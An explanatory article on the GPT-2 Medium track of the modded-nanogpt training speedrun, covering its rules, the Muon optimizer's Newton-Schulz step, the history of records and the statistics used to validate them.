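# The GPT-2 Medium track of the modded-nanogpt speedrun

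## The task, the baseline and the rules

The modded-nanogpt speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on eight Nvidia H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use for AI. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started it in 2024. Anyone may submit a training script, and a script that beats the best time becomes the new record.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the speedrun's two tracks by their starting points. On the Small track, the model has to reach a loss of 3.28 or lower, the level of a 124-million-parameter reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, while the Medium track's target is 2.92, the level of a 350-million-parameter reproduction of GPT-2 Medium. The Medium reproduction took 5.8 hours to train. By November 2025, reaching the same loss took an average of 22.91 minutes over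 26 runs, as the pseudonymous contributor snimu (2025) reported in *New Medium WR*.

METR is interested in the contest because its history is public. Contributors publish the code and a description with each record, so an outsider can see roughly how much time each idea saved. But most of the ideas that people tried and dropped are undocumented.

### What the model learns, and how the contest scores it

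Given a stretch of text, a language model of this kind assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of one, about four characters of ordinary English by the OpenAI rule of thumb used in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025). GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. During training, the script feeds the model real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

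The validation loss measures how well this works on text that the model never trained on. For each of N tokens, take the probability p that the model gave to the true token, take the natural logarithm, flip the sign, and average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

The loss L is measured in nats per token, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits per token. The perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

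| | Loss (nats) | Bits per token | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 15.62 | 50,257 | 0.002% |
| Small track target | 3.28 | 4.73 | 26.6 | 3.8% |
| Medium track target | 2.92 | 4.21 | 18.5 | 5.4% |

The last column is a geometric mean, equal to one divided by the perplexity. The gap of 0.36 nats between the two targets means that a model at the Medium target gives the true token, on average, about 1.43 times the probability that a model at the other target does.

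*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), the contest's README, also states the Small target in a stricter form. The entrant must produce a probability model of language that gives the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation set a joint probability of at least exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760). For the Medium track, 3.28 becomes 2.92. Any valid probability model counts under this definition. For instance, an entrant may let the model read longer stretches of text at validation than it did in training, which can improve its predictions by giving it more earlier text to use.

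### The parts of the model and of a training run

GPT-2 is a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. Schwartz's *scaling gpt2* lists their dimensions. Small has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Medium has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. The two larger models have 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

All four are transformers and process text in the same way. The model first looks up each token's vector in the embedding, a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vectors then go through the layers in turn. In each layer, attention lets every position gather information from earlier positions by taking a weighted average of vectors called values, one per position, with larger weights where the positions match better. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, using two large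 matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the position's vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a matrix called the head turns each vector into 50,257 scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

Unlike GPT-2, the speedrun scripts look up additional vectors, called value embeddings, for each token and add them to the values inside attention (snimu, 2025, *modded nanogpt value embeddings*). Several of the later gains on the Medium track involve these embeddings.

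At each training step, the script computes the loss on a batch of text and the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimizer is the rule that converts gradients into parameter changes. The learning rate sets how large those changes are, and scripts usually lower it towards the end of a run, in a phase called the cooldown. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Most language models train with AdamW or a related optimizer, but the speedrun has its own, Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix nearly orthogonal before applying it.

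A run's time is the number of steps needed to reach the target multiplied by the time per step. Some changes make each step slower but still shorten the run because they reduce the number of steps enough.

### Karpathy's baseline

The contest grew out of two teaching projects by Andrej Karpathy. The first, *nanoGPT*, consists of a training loop and a model definition of about 300 lines each. It reproduced GPT-2 Small in about four days on eight A100s, the GPU generation before the H100. The second, *llm.c*, does the same work in C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. It also includes a version in the Python library PyTorch that Karpathy calls a slightly tweaked nanoGPT.

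Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by 28 May 2024 a model of GPT-2 Small's size could be trained in 90 minutes on eight A100s. The same run takes 45 minutes on H100s, and that is the first entry on the Small track. It used 10 billion of the 18.5 trillion tokens that Thomas reports for FineWeb, a public collection of web text hosted by Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text from 8 million documents, which Thomas estimates at around 10 billion tokens as well.

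Jordan created his repository on 1 June 2024, four days after Willison's note, according to Ecosyste.ms' index entry *Modded-NanoGPT*. His code started from llm.c's PyTorch version. The Medium track's first speedrun entry, a scaled-up Small script that took 29.3 minutes, is dated 18 January 2025. The index entry's copy of the README as it stood on 16 February 2025 has no second track, so Jordan must have published the table some weeks after the first runs.

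Jordan and colleagues list the Medium baseline, dated 28 May 2024, with 350 million parameters and a time of 5.8 hours. They judge the resulting model to be similar in performance to the original GPT-2 Medium. Their table gives no token count for it, but the Small baseline allows a rough estimate. That run processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes with 124 million parameters. If the time per token grows in proportion to the parameters, a 350-million-parameter model would process about 27 billion tokens in 5.8 hours. The true figure could well be higher, since larger matrices tend to use a GPU more fully.

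The *Model Card for llm.c GPT2_350M* describes a separate run with the same code, which gives an idea of the usual settings, though it is not the baseline and it trained on a somewhat different mix of text. The run used a batch size of 524,288 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over 700 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Training covered 10.3 billion tokens in 19,622 steps and took around 30 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

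Karpathy wanted the baseline code, llm.c, to be readable as well as fast. He wrote that he might reject a change that improved speed by 2% but added 500 lines of complicated code. Speedrunners have no reason to reject such a change. Some of the speedup from 5.8 hours to 23 minutes therefore comes from giving up readability for speed, and would have been possible without any new discoveries about training.

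### The rules

Jordan and colleagues set three rules for the Small track and apply them to the Medium track with the lower target and one exception.

Entrants may not alter the stream of training or validation tokens, so they cannot choose better text or change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They may divide the stream into batches of any size and sequences of any length, and they may stop training once the model reaches the target loss. In January 2025 a contributor called alexjc ran the Small track in 2.77 minutes using a tokenizer with a vocabulary nearly half the size, which saved a lot of arithmetic in the embedding and the head. Jordan lists the run as notable but does not count it.

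How much would a free choice of text be worth? Some figures from another text collection, OpenWebText, give an idea. In *reproducing gpt2*, a guide to nanoGPT, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has a loss of about 3.11 there and GPT-2 Medium 2.84. After some further training on OpenWebText itself, Small gets to about 2.85. Familiarity with the kind of text was worth about as much as nearly tripling the model. (The same figures show why nobody should compare the 2.92 of the speedrun with a loss on some other collection.)

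Runs of the same script end with slightly different losses, so a script whose mean loss is just above the target will sometimes finish below it by chance. The rules therefore require entrants to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the mean loss is at or below the target, though individual runs may miss it.

The usual test is a one-sided t-test, and the margins can be small. In August 2025, before submitting a new Medium record, snimu (2025), in *record 2025-08-28; medium track; two more value-embeddings*, reran the existing record's script 28 times, with two error-prone pieces of code removed. The mean loss was 2.919737 and the standard deviation 0.000784. Dividing the standard deviation by √28 gives a standard error of 0.000148. The mean is 0.000263 below the target, or 1.78 standard errors, which gives p = 0.043. The test script printed a pass because it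 used a threshold of 0.05, but the result misses the contest's stricter threshold, which would have required a mean of about 2.9196 with the same number of runs and the same scatter. Eleven of the 28 runs finished above 2.92. The older script may still meet the target on average, but these runs do not establish that to the standard required of new records.

Jordan and colleagues waive the test for systems changes, which affect how the GPUs carry out the arithmetic and pass data to one another but not the mathematics of the training. The waiver was added after the February 2025 README. It saves entrants a good deal of money, but it has already failed once. The holder of the Small track's 24th record ran the statistics anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and in all likelihood 22 and 25, had a true mean loss of 3.281, which is 0.001 too high. Jordan suspects a change he made while re-timing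 an older record, when he altered some constants that convert the head to 8-bit numbers, expecting a small improvement. He let the four records stand. The excess is tiny, but several Small track records, including the 23rd and 24th, gained less than a second, and without the test a systems change that slightly harms the loss can go unnoticed.

The remaining rule restricts compiler settings. PyTorch can translate a script into faster GPU programs, called kernels, before the run starts. Extra compiler settings can save a few more seconds but require a very long wait, and Jordan banned them after the 21st Small record. Medium entrants may use one of them, coordinate-descent tuning, which searches for faster versions of the kernels. The README marks it as switched on after the sixth Medium record.

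### What the clock leaves out

Compilation time does not count towards a record. On the late-2025 version of the Small script, compilation adds around seven minutes to the first run, which is longer than the training takes. Coordinate-descent tuning added about 25 minutes more when the Small track still allowed it, and saved about three seconds of timed running. If compile times are similar on the Medium track, an entrant there spends as long waiting for compilation as on the timed run.

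Kernels also run slowly the first few times. Until early 2025, the scripts handled this by leaving the first ten steps of real training untimed. Jordan replaced this with an untimed warm-up on dummy data, so all the real training is now timed. The change added 0.85 seconds. Together with the ban on tuning, it raised the 21st Small record from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, with no change to the model.

The recorded time also excludes the experiments behind an entry. A 23-minute record may have taken hundreds of hours of GPU time to develop.

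### The target fixes the loss, not the size

"350M" describes Karpathy's baseline and does not limit entrants. Beyond the three rules, Jordan and colleagues write, "anything and everything is fair game", which includes the number of parameters. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives a limit for the Small track of at most about 124 million parameters active for each token, "with some minor variation". The README's rules include no such limit, so it is safer to read that figure as a description of what Small entrants have done.

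The Medium scripts depart from GPT-2 Medium's design. In August 2025 snimu described the script to beat as adding value embeddings at the first three and last three layers, numbered 0, 1, 2, 13, 14 and 15, so the model had 16 layers, compared with GPT-2 Medium's 24. The value embeddings, however, add many parameters. Each is a table with a row for every token in the vocabulary, and at GPT-2 Medium's width of 1,024, one table holds 51 million parameters. The model reads only one row of the table per token, so the table adds almost no computation.

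## The first speedrun record and its tuning, January to April 2025

In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the Small track's script, which people had spent seven months improving for that track, and cut the Medium time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes in one entry, a factor of 11.9. Over the next three months, he and three other contributors cut it by another 16%, to 24.5 minutes.

### What Jordan carried over

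Two days before Jordan's entry, the Small track had reached its 20th record, at 2.992 minutes compared with Karpathy's 45. By then, most parts of the Small script differed from GPT-2.

GPT-2 marks a token's position by adding a learned vector to the token's embedding. The speedrun script uses rotary embeddings instead. Attention compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another, and the script rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position, so the match depends on how far apart the two positions are. Before the comparison, QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard length, which stops the attention scores from growing as the weights grow.

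The script replaces the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLP with squared ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and squares positive ones. It also sets the last matrix of every attention and MLP block to zero (zero-initialised projections), so each block adds nothing at first and gradually begins to contribute during training.

Skip connections give later layers direct access to earlier results. One kind mixes the token's original embedding back into the input of every layer. Another, modeled on the image-processing network U-net, adds the outputs of the first half of the layers to the inputs of the second half, in reverse order.

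Value embeddings combine the value v that attention computes at a position with a vector e that a table holds for the token there. Attention then uses λ₁v + λ₂e, where λ₁ and λ₂ are learned numbers. According to snimu, the Medium script has three such tables and uses the first in layers 0 and 13, the second in layers 1 and 14, and the third in layers 2 and 15.

Sliding-window attention limits how far back each position can attend. A short window reduces computation, and the script widens the window as training goes on.

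The scaled-up model probably already had the 16 layers of the August 2025 script, with no attention in layer 7, since none of the records in between lists a change of depth. If its vectors had 1,024 numbers, like GPT-2 Medium's, each attention block would have four 1,024 × 1,024 matrices and each MLP the equivalent of eight, for 197 million parameters in the layers. The input embedding, the head and the three value embeddings would add 258 million, for a total of about 455 million.

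That is more than the baseline's 350 million, but the model does less arithmetic per token. Only the layers and the head involve matrix multiplications, and on these assumptions they hold 249 million parameters, compared with about 353 million in GPT-2 Medium. So part of the speedup comes from doing about 30% less arithmetic per token, not counting the comparisons inside attention.

### How Muon works

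Muon updates one weight matrix at a time. At each step it first blends the new gradient G into a running average M, called the momentum, which smooths out the differences between batches:

M ← 0.95 M + 0.05 G

N = 0.95 M + 0.05 G

The second line counts the newest gradient a little extra, a variant called Nesterov momentum. An ordinary momentum optimizer would now subtract a multiple of N from the weights. Muon instead divides N by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), calls the result X, and applies this replacement five times:

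X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

It then multiplies the result by the learning rate, with a correction for matrices that are not square, and subtracts it from the weights.

The replacement is a Newton-Schulz iteration. To see what it does, write X as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values. Multiplying a vector by X splits it along the directions in V, stretches each component by its singular value and sends it out along the matching direction in U. Because UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices, they drop out of the products, so (XXᵀ)X equals US³Vᵀ and (XXᵀ)²X equals US⁵Vᵀ. Each iteration therefore leaves every direction alone and changes each singular value s to

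3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Dividing by the norm has already ensured that no s starts above 1. Here is what happens to four of them:

| Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0041 | 0.014 | 0.048 |

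Each iteration multiplies a tiny value by 3.4445, since its higher powers are negligible. Once the value is large enough, the negative cubic term stops the growth, and the value then fluctuates near 1, between 0.68 and 1.13 according to *Modded-NanoGPT*. Other coefficients would bring every value to exactly 1, but more slowly. Jordan and his collaborators found by experiment that the scatter hardly matters, so they chose coefficients that make the polynomial as steep as possible near zero, which let them use only five iterations.

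Five iterations are too few in the bottom rows of the table. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) points out that directions with small singular values fail to reach the common scale, and that little was known about how many such directions there are as training proceeds or models grow.

One explanation for evening out the singular values is that a few directions dominate the raw updates, while weaker directions carry information about rarer patterns that the model also needs to learn. Evening out the values lets the model learn from both at a similar speed. There is also a geometric argument in leloykun's *What's Muon?*. If we limit how much an update may stretch any input vector, UVᵀ gives the largest first-order drop in the loss of all updates within that limit. Updates that lie between the raw gradient and UVᵀ also reduce the loss, which would explain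 why a rough approximation works.

The geometry is probably only part of the explanation, though. In *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, kvfrans compared the spread of singular values across optimizers. Muon's values were almost exactly 1, while the spread was around 2 to 3 for a rival called SOAP and around 12 for Adam. kvfrans still concluded that accuracy on this measure does not fully explain which optimizer performs best.

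*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Muon optimizer for the matrices inside the layers and AdamW for the embeddings, the head and all single numbers and vectors. The speedrun accordingly uses a version of Adam to train the input embedding, the value embeddings, the head and learned numbers such as the λs. If the count above is right, Adam trains more than half of the Medium model's parameters.

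The method came out of another speedrun, in which Jordan and others competed to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using Newton-Schulz in a draft paper that Bernstein sent to Jordan's group. Computing the singular value decomposition directly would have been too slow. The iteration adds little computation because the amount depends on the size of the matrix and not on the amount of text in the batch. For a square matrix of width d and a batch of B tokens, five iterations increase the arithmetic in a step by a fraction of about 5d/B, which is 1% for a width of 1,024 and a batch of 524,288 tokens. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that Muon adds under 2% to the running time and needs about 1.5 times less data than Adam for the same result. PyTorch now includes Muon among its optimizers.

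### How much of the jump is Muon?

The Medium track's records don't show how much each part contributed to the 11.9-fold speedup, because record 2 is a single entry with no runs in between. Measuring this would require removing the parts from the scaled-up script one at a time and retuning what was left. Even then, the separate effects might not multiply to 11.9, because each part's effect depends on which others are present.

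However, the Small track has a step-by-step log, and its first 20 records together give a comparable speedup of 15.0 times. Here are those records, grouped by their main change.

| Small track records | Main change | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary embeddings | 1.43 |
| 3, 4 | Muon and its first improvements | 1.41 |
| 5, 8, 9, 11–18 | Architecture and attention | 4.9 |
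| 6, 7, 10 | Faster execution | 1.33 |
| 19, 20 | 8-bit head and a mixture of other changes | 1.14 |

The entry that introduced Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. Jordan and colleagues state 1.35, which does not match the times in the log. The architecture entries together gained far more, and two of them were especially large. Record 5, which introduced squared ReLU, zero-initialised projections and QK-norm, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. Record 12, which replaced the attention code and allowed much longer sequences, cut it from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

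These groups are rough. Record 11 doubled the learning rate and added the U-net connections, record 15 includes assorted code optimizations, and record 12 came as much from faster software as from architecture. The order also matters, because Muon arrived when the rest of the model was still close to GPT-2.

In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, flukeskywalker raised a more serious problem with the log. Its best AdamW time is the 31.4 minutes of record 2, which used an old architecture, and nobody had tested how fast AdamW would be on a modern one. So flukeskywalker selected the ingredients from the repository's history that are now standard and built two tuned 12-layer models from them, leaving out less common features such as value embeddings, sliding windows and 8-bit arithmetic. The model with Adam reached the Small target in 10 minutes 15 seconds, and the one with Muon in 6 minutes 7 seconds.

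Ordinary modern practice with Adam gives a 4.4x speedup over Karpathy's 45 minutes, so a good part of the headline gain comes from the dated starting point. Muon's speedup also appears larger than in the log, at 1.68x instead of 1.26x. The comparison is not an exact one, because the Adam model uses the same table for the embedding and the head, while the Muon model caps its output scores. flukeskywalker lacked the computing power to tune these differences away. Separating the embedding from the head gave a 1.11x speedup in the Small log. If it gave the same speedup here, Muon and the cap together would account for about 1.5x.

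A third track, added later to Jordan's repository, provides a cleaner test of optimizers. Entrants compete to reach a target loss in the fewest steps, with the data and a 124-million-parameter architecture fixed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) explains that they may change only the optimizer and related settings. In Jordan's own baselines from April 2026, listed in *Leaderboard*, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.274 and Muon took 3,500. AdamW therefore needed 1.61 times as many steps, though the difference in time was slightly smaller because Muon's steps are slower.

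Even this AdamW baseline may not be as good as it could be, and small differences in setup can distort comparisons of optimizers. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that a new optimizer's advantage can shrink when just one setting is slightly off. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that many comparisons don't separate Muon's effect from those of QK-norm, weight decay or a different treatment of the learning rate. Muon's baseline could also be improved. Slightly raising the learning rate and weight decay cut one of Jordan's Muon runs from 3,600 steps to 3,500. By mid-May, AI agents run by Prime Intellect had reached 2,930 steps with modified forms of Muon combined with SOAP.

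An open contest offers some protection against a poorly tuned Adam baseline. Muon's steps take longer than Adam's, so anyone who could make Adam learn as much per step could set a record by putting it back into the script. Nobody had done so on the Small track by its 41st record in October 2025. The protection is limited because contributors had by then tuned everything else in the script around Muon, and an entrant switching to Adam would have to redo much of that work.

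This evidence suggests that Muon speeds up training by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 at the Small track's model size. If the same is true for the Medium model, the other changes in record 2 account for a speedup of at least a factor of 7.

### Records 3 to 8

After the big jump, contributors on the Medium track changed a few things at a time.

| Record | Date | Time (minutes) | Time saved | Main changes | Contributor |
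|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 348 | – | llm.c baseline | Karpathy and others |
| 2 | 18 Jan 2025 | 29.3 | 91.6% | Scaled-up Small script | Jordan |
| 3 | 8 Feb 2025 | 28.1 | 4.1% | Weight decay | Jordan |
| 4 | 14 Feb 2025 | 27.7 | 1.4% | New Newton-Schulz coefficients | leloykun |
| 5 | 6 Mar 2025 | 27.2 | 1.8% | Longer cooldown | YouJiacheng |
| 6 | 25 Mar 2025 | 25.95 | 4.6% | More weight decay in the MLPs, new skip pattern, overlapped communication | YouJiacheng |
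| 7 | 16 Apr 2025 | 25.29 | 2.5% | 8-bit head removed, new softcap, faster Muon | YouJiacheng |
| 8 | 22 Apr 2025 | 24.50 | 3.1% | Larger attention window on a new schedule | jadenj3o |

Muon's updates are about the same size however small the gradient is, so without weight decay the weights tend to keep growing and each update changes them by a smaller fraction. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that weight decay raises the loss early in training and lowers it at the end, which suggests that it helps more in longer runs. The two tracks are consistent with this, since the Small script still had Muon's weight decay set to zero in July 2025.

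The new Newton-Schulz coefficients also helped only on the longer track. leloykun realised that the five iterations need not share the same three coefficients. Early iterations can be steep, to raise the small singular values, and later ones can be gentler, to bring the values close to 1. He searched for the 15 coefficients by gradient descent, with penalties to stop singular values from blowing up or changing sign. He, YouJiacheng and Jordan had tried this on the Small track months before, without any gain. His explanation is that steepness matters most early in training, when a few directions dominate the gradient, and that precision matters more in longer runs. The saving was small, at 1.4%. A later change to the same step on the Small track also gained little. In September 2025, a contributor replaced Newton-Schulz there with a method called Polar Express, and the record improved by less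 than half a second.

YouJiacheng found that the earlier entries had started the cooldown too late, and record 5 lengthened it. A high learning rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights jumping around the values they should settle on. Lowering the rate lets them settle, but doing so too early gives up time at the fast rate. The cooldown therefore has to start just early enough for the weights to settle by the end of training.

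The gain in record 6 is harder to break down than those in earlier records. YouJiacheng doubled the weight decay in the MLPs, changed the normalisation in attention and rearranged the skip connections, all of which affect what the model learns. He also made the GPUs exchange gradients while the optimizer was already running, which only saves time. Part of the gain may come from coordinate-descent tuning. The note in *Modded-NanoGPT* does not make it entirely clear whether the record run used this setting, but an asterisk beside the time suggests that it did. The setting saved about 3 seconds on the Small track, or 1.7% of the run. The same percentage of the Medium run would be 28 seconds, more than a third of the 75 seconds that record 6 gained.

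Record 7 stopped computing the head with 8-bit numbers, a technique that had helped on the Small track in its 19th record. GPUs multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but less precisely. The head makes up about 32% of the parameters that the Small model multiplies with at each token, but only about 21% in the Medium model, by the size estimate above. The faster arithmetic therefore saves relatively less time in the Medium model, while the rounding errors remain. This is a plausible reason for the removal, but the entry combines it with other changes and doesn't report its separate effect.

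One of those changes was to the softcap, a function that keeps the head's scores within a fixed range before they become probabilities. The Small script used a scaled hyperbolic tangent, c·tanh(z/c), where z is the raw score and c the limit. YouJiacheng switched to an inverse square root unit, whose usual form is z/√(1 + (z/c)²). Both functions leave small scores almost unchanged and never exceed c, but the second flattens out more slowly. At z = 3c its slope is 0.032, against 0.010 for the tangent version, so a score that is far too high still receives a usable correction. The entry also changed how Muon's work is divided among the GPUs and merged some weight matrices, both of which make steps faster.

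In record 8, jadenj3o doubled the attention window's final size and made the window grow along a cubic curve during training. A wider window lets the model use more of the earlier text, but each extra token adds computation at every position. Widening it gradually keeps computation low in the early steps, when the model is mostly learning short-range patterns.

The original run of record 8's script took 24.84 minutes. The table's 24.50 comes from a reproduction, so 20 seconds of record 8's 47-second lead over record 7 came without any change to the training. In snimu's August 2025 reruns, which used a newer version of PyTorch and slightly trimmed code, the script's 5,960 steps took 24.15 minutes. These differences between runs of the same script are about as large as a gain of a few per cent, so the next records can only be measured fairly against 24.15 minutes.

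## Seven later records, tested over repeated runs

Between August and November 2025, contributors submitted seven more Medium records, which cut the time from 24.15 to 22.91 minutes, or 5%. snimu made four of them. dominikkallusky (2025) submitted one with two colleagues, and acutkosky submitted two, *Medium track WR, ema on top of muon, includes PR124* (2025) and *Update Smoothing + Snoo*. Gains this small are easy to confuse with random variation, so the contributors ran most of the scripts dozens of times.

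| Submitted (2025) | Main change | Steps | Mean time (seconds) | Runs | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | Two more value embeddings | 5,820 | 1,427.7 | 37 | snimu |
| By mid-September | Second input embedding | 5,690 | about 1,411 | – | snimu |
| September | Snoo optimizer | 5,640 | 1,404.0 | 30 | dominikkallusky |
| September | Smoothed Muon updates | 5,610 | 1,411.0 | 160 | acutkosky |
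| By early October | Smoothed updates and Snoo | 5,590 | 1,405.7 | 160 | acutkosky |
| October | Backout | 5,550 | 1,384.6 | 22 | snimu |
| 3 November | Smear-MTP | 5,535 | 1,374.7 | 26 | snimu |

The times come from different machines, which is why they don't fall steadily.

The official table was months out of date. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the README from after 24 October still ended with record 8, from April. Larry Dial, a collaborator who reviews submissions for the repository, did not have enough computing power to check the Medium entries. He merged the August submission on 2 December and the November one on 31 December. Meanwhile, entrants had to build on each other's unmerged code. In September, dominikkallusky and acutkosky separately improved the same unmerged script, and acutkosky then combined the two improvements.

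The latest known Medium record is Smear-MTP, at 22.91 minutes, but there may be later ones. An AI-generated summary of the repository, lzwjava's *NanoGPT Speedrun*, reports 18 Medium entries in the records folder by March 2026, three more than the 15 records described so far. But it also reports 89 Small entries, while METR counts 77 Small records up to the same month, so the folder probably includes some reruns.

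### More value embeddings

snimu added two value embeddings to the existing three and kept the pattern in which each serves one early and one late layer. The five apply to layers 0 and 11, 1 and 12, 2 and 13, 3 and 14, and 4 and 15. The new tables hold about 103 million parameters.

With them the model learned more per step and needed 5,820 steps instead of 5,960, but each step took 245.3 milliseconds instead of 243.1. Running 140 fewer steps saved 34.0 seconds and the slower steps added 12.7, so the mean time fell by 21.3 seconds, from 1,449.0 to 1,427.7. A few unusually slow runs raised the new mean, and the median fell by 24.9 seconds.

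snimu first gave the old script's length as 5,890 steps. YouJiacheng remembered 5,960, and snimu confirmed that the lower figure was a typing error. It would have halved the apparent saving in steps and implied that adding two tables made each step slightly faster.

Why stop at five? snimu also tried other numbers, with one run for each:

| Value embeddings | Seconds to reach 2.92 | Rank by steps needed |
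|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,436 | 5th |
| 4 | 1,422 | 4th |
| 5 | 1,410 | 3rd |
| 6 | 1,428 | 2nd |
| 7 | 1,444 | 6th |
| 8 | 1,425 | 1st |

More embeddings meant fewer steps in every run except the one with seven. snimu treats that run as an outlier and concludes that beyond five embeddings, the extra time per step outweighs the extra learning. This is plausible, but the runs can't establish it. Final losses from repeated runs of the same script have a standard deviation of 0.0008 or 0.0009, so two runs often differ by 0.001 by chance.

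The other experiments went back to three embeddings. The learned weights nearly switch off the value embeddings in the early layers, so snimu expected that they could be dropped there to save a little time. But removing the value embedding from any single layer raised the loss. Removing them from layers 0 and 1 together was worse, and removing them from layers 0, 1 and 2 was worse still. Moving the early ones one layer later also hurt, and moving them two layers later hurt more. With only two tables, sharing each between an early and a late layer worked better than sharing it between neighbouring layers. Most of these were again single runs, but nearly all favoured the original pattern.

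snimu tested one rearrangement more thoroughly. With five embeddings, 17 runs reversed the pairing, so that layer 0 shared with 15, 1 with 14 and so on. The mean loss was 2.9196, which snimu compares with 2.9194 for the usual order, calling the difference tiny. But the 37 logged runs of the record average 2.9191, and 2.9194 is the upper end of their confidence interval. The real gap is therefore about 0.0005, a little under two standard errors, and the reversed pairing probably does some harm.

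snimu's next record almost certainly supplied the script that both September entrants built on. It gives the model a second input embedding. As snimu (2025) explains in *trying other peoples ideas*, every layer now receives

x ← λ₀x + λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂

where x is the output of the previous layer and e₁ and e₂ are the token's vectors in the two tables. Because each layer learns its own λs, each gets its own blend of e₁ and e₂, almost as if it had a separate embedding table. Third, fourth and fifth tables reduced the loss per step further but made the run slower overall. Other contributors suggested variations, such as building each value embedding from several tables or giving every layer a small table of its own. Some of them learned more per step, but none reached 2.92 sooner.

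### Snoo, and how many runs are enough

Snoo (Sparse Nesterov Outer Optimizer) works on top of the existing optimizers. It saves a copy of the weights, θ_old, and lets Muon and Adam train normally for 28 steps, which brings the weights to θ_new. It then goes back to θ_old and treats the whole displacement as if it were a single gradient. In the usual form of Nesterov momentum, the update is

d = θ_old − θ_new

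b ← μb + d

θ ← θ_old − η(d + μb)

Here b is a momentum carried from one block of 28 steps to the next, μ sets how much of it is kept, and η is a learning rate. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the weights would equal θ_new and Snoo would have no effect. With momentum, displacements that keep pointing the same way add up, while those that reverse from block to block largely cancel. A run of 5,640 steps has about 200 of these outer updates, so they add little computation, though the saved weights and the momentum take up memory. dominikkallusky says that Snoo smooths the path of training and favours flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, but the submission includes no test of that explanation.

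The first version ran for 60 fewer steps than its predecessor. Its mean loss over 42 runs was 2.919656 (p = 0.011), which missed the contest's threshold of p = 0.01. Dial suggested adding some steps back. He warned that if records sat this close to the target, "nobody can contribute without burning money on 80+ runs". dominikkallusky added ten steps and did 30 new runs, which gave a mean loss of 2.919616 (p = 0.003) and a time of 1,404.0 seconds.

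acutkosky then repeated the test on another machine. In 80 runs of what was probably the first version, the mean loss was 2.919946 and p was 0.28. Another 80 runs, with 5,640 steps, gave 2.919738 and p = 0.005. The revised script does seem to meet the target, but it needed some luck to show this in 30 runs. To find out how much, acutkosky drew 1,000 random samples of 40 losses from the 80. Only 32% of the samples had a p-value below 0.01.

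acutkosky's own first submission had the same problem. It averages each Muon update with the preceding ones, after the Newton-Schulz step. Four separate sets of 40 runs gave p-values of 0.010, 0.025, 0.135 and 0.009, of which only the last passes, the first being 0.0103 before rounding. The 160 runs together give p = 0.00003. An entrant who could afford only 40 runs would probably have had to withdraw a script that did meet the target.

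The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. If the standard deviation is 0.0008, a script whose true mean is 0.0005 below the target needs about 17 runs for an even chance of passing, and one that is 0.00025 below needs about 60. Each run uses eight GPUs for over 23 minutes, or about three GPU-hours. acutkosky reported more than 700 runs across the two submissions to establish gains of a few seconds, which comes to over 2,000 GPU-hours. At the $3.44 an hour that *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* quotes for an H100 in 2024, those runs would cost more than $7,000.

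Dial prefers wider margins. Losses for small track records are usually 0.001 to 0.002 below the target, and he generally drops an idea if he can't get p < 0.01 in fewer than ten runs. The combined record by acutkosky moved toward a wider margin, with a mean loss of 2.919547, and 85% of samples of 40 runs passed.

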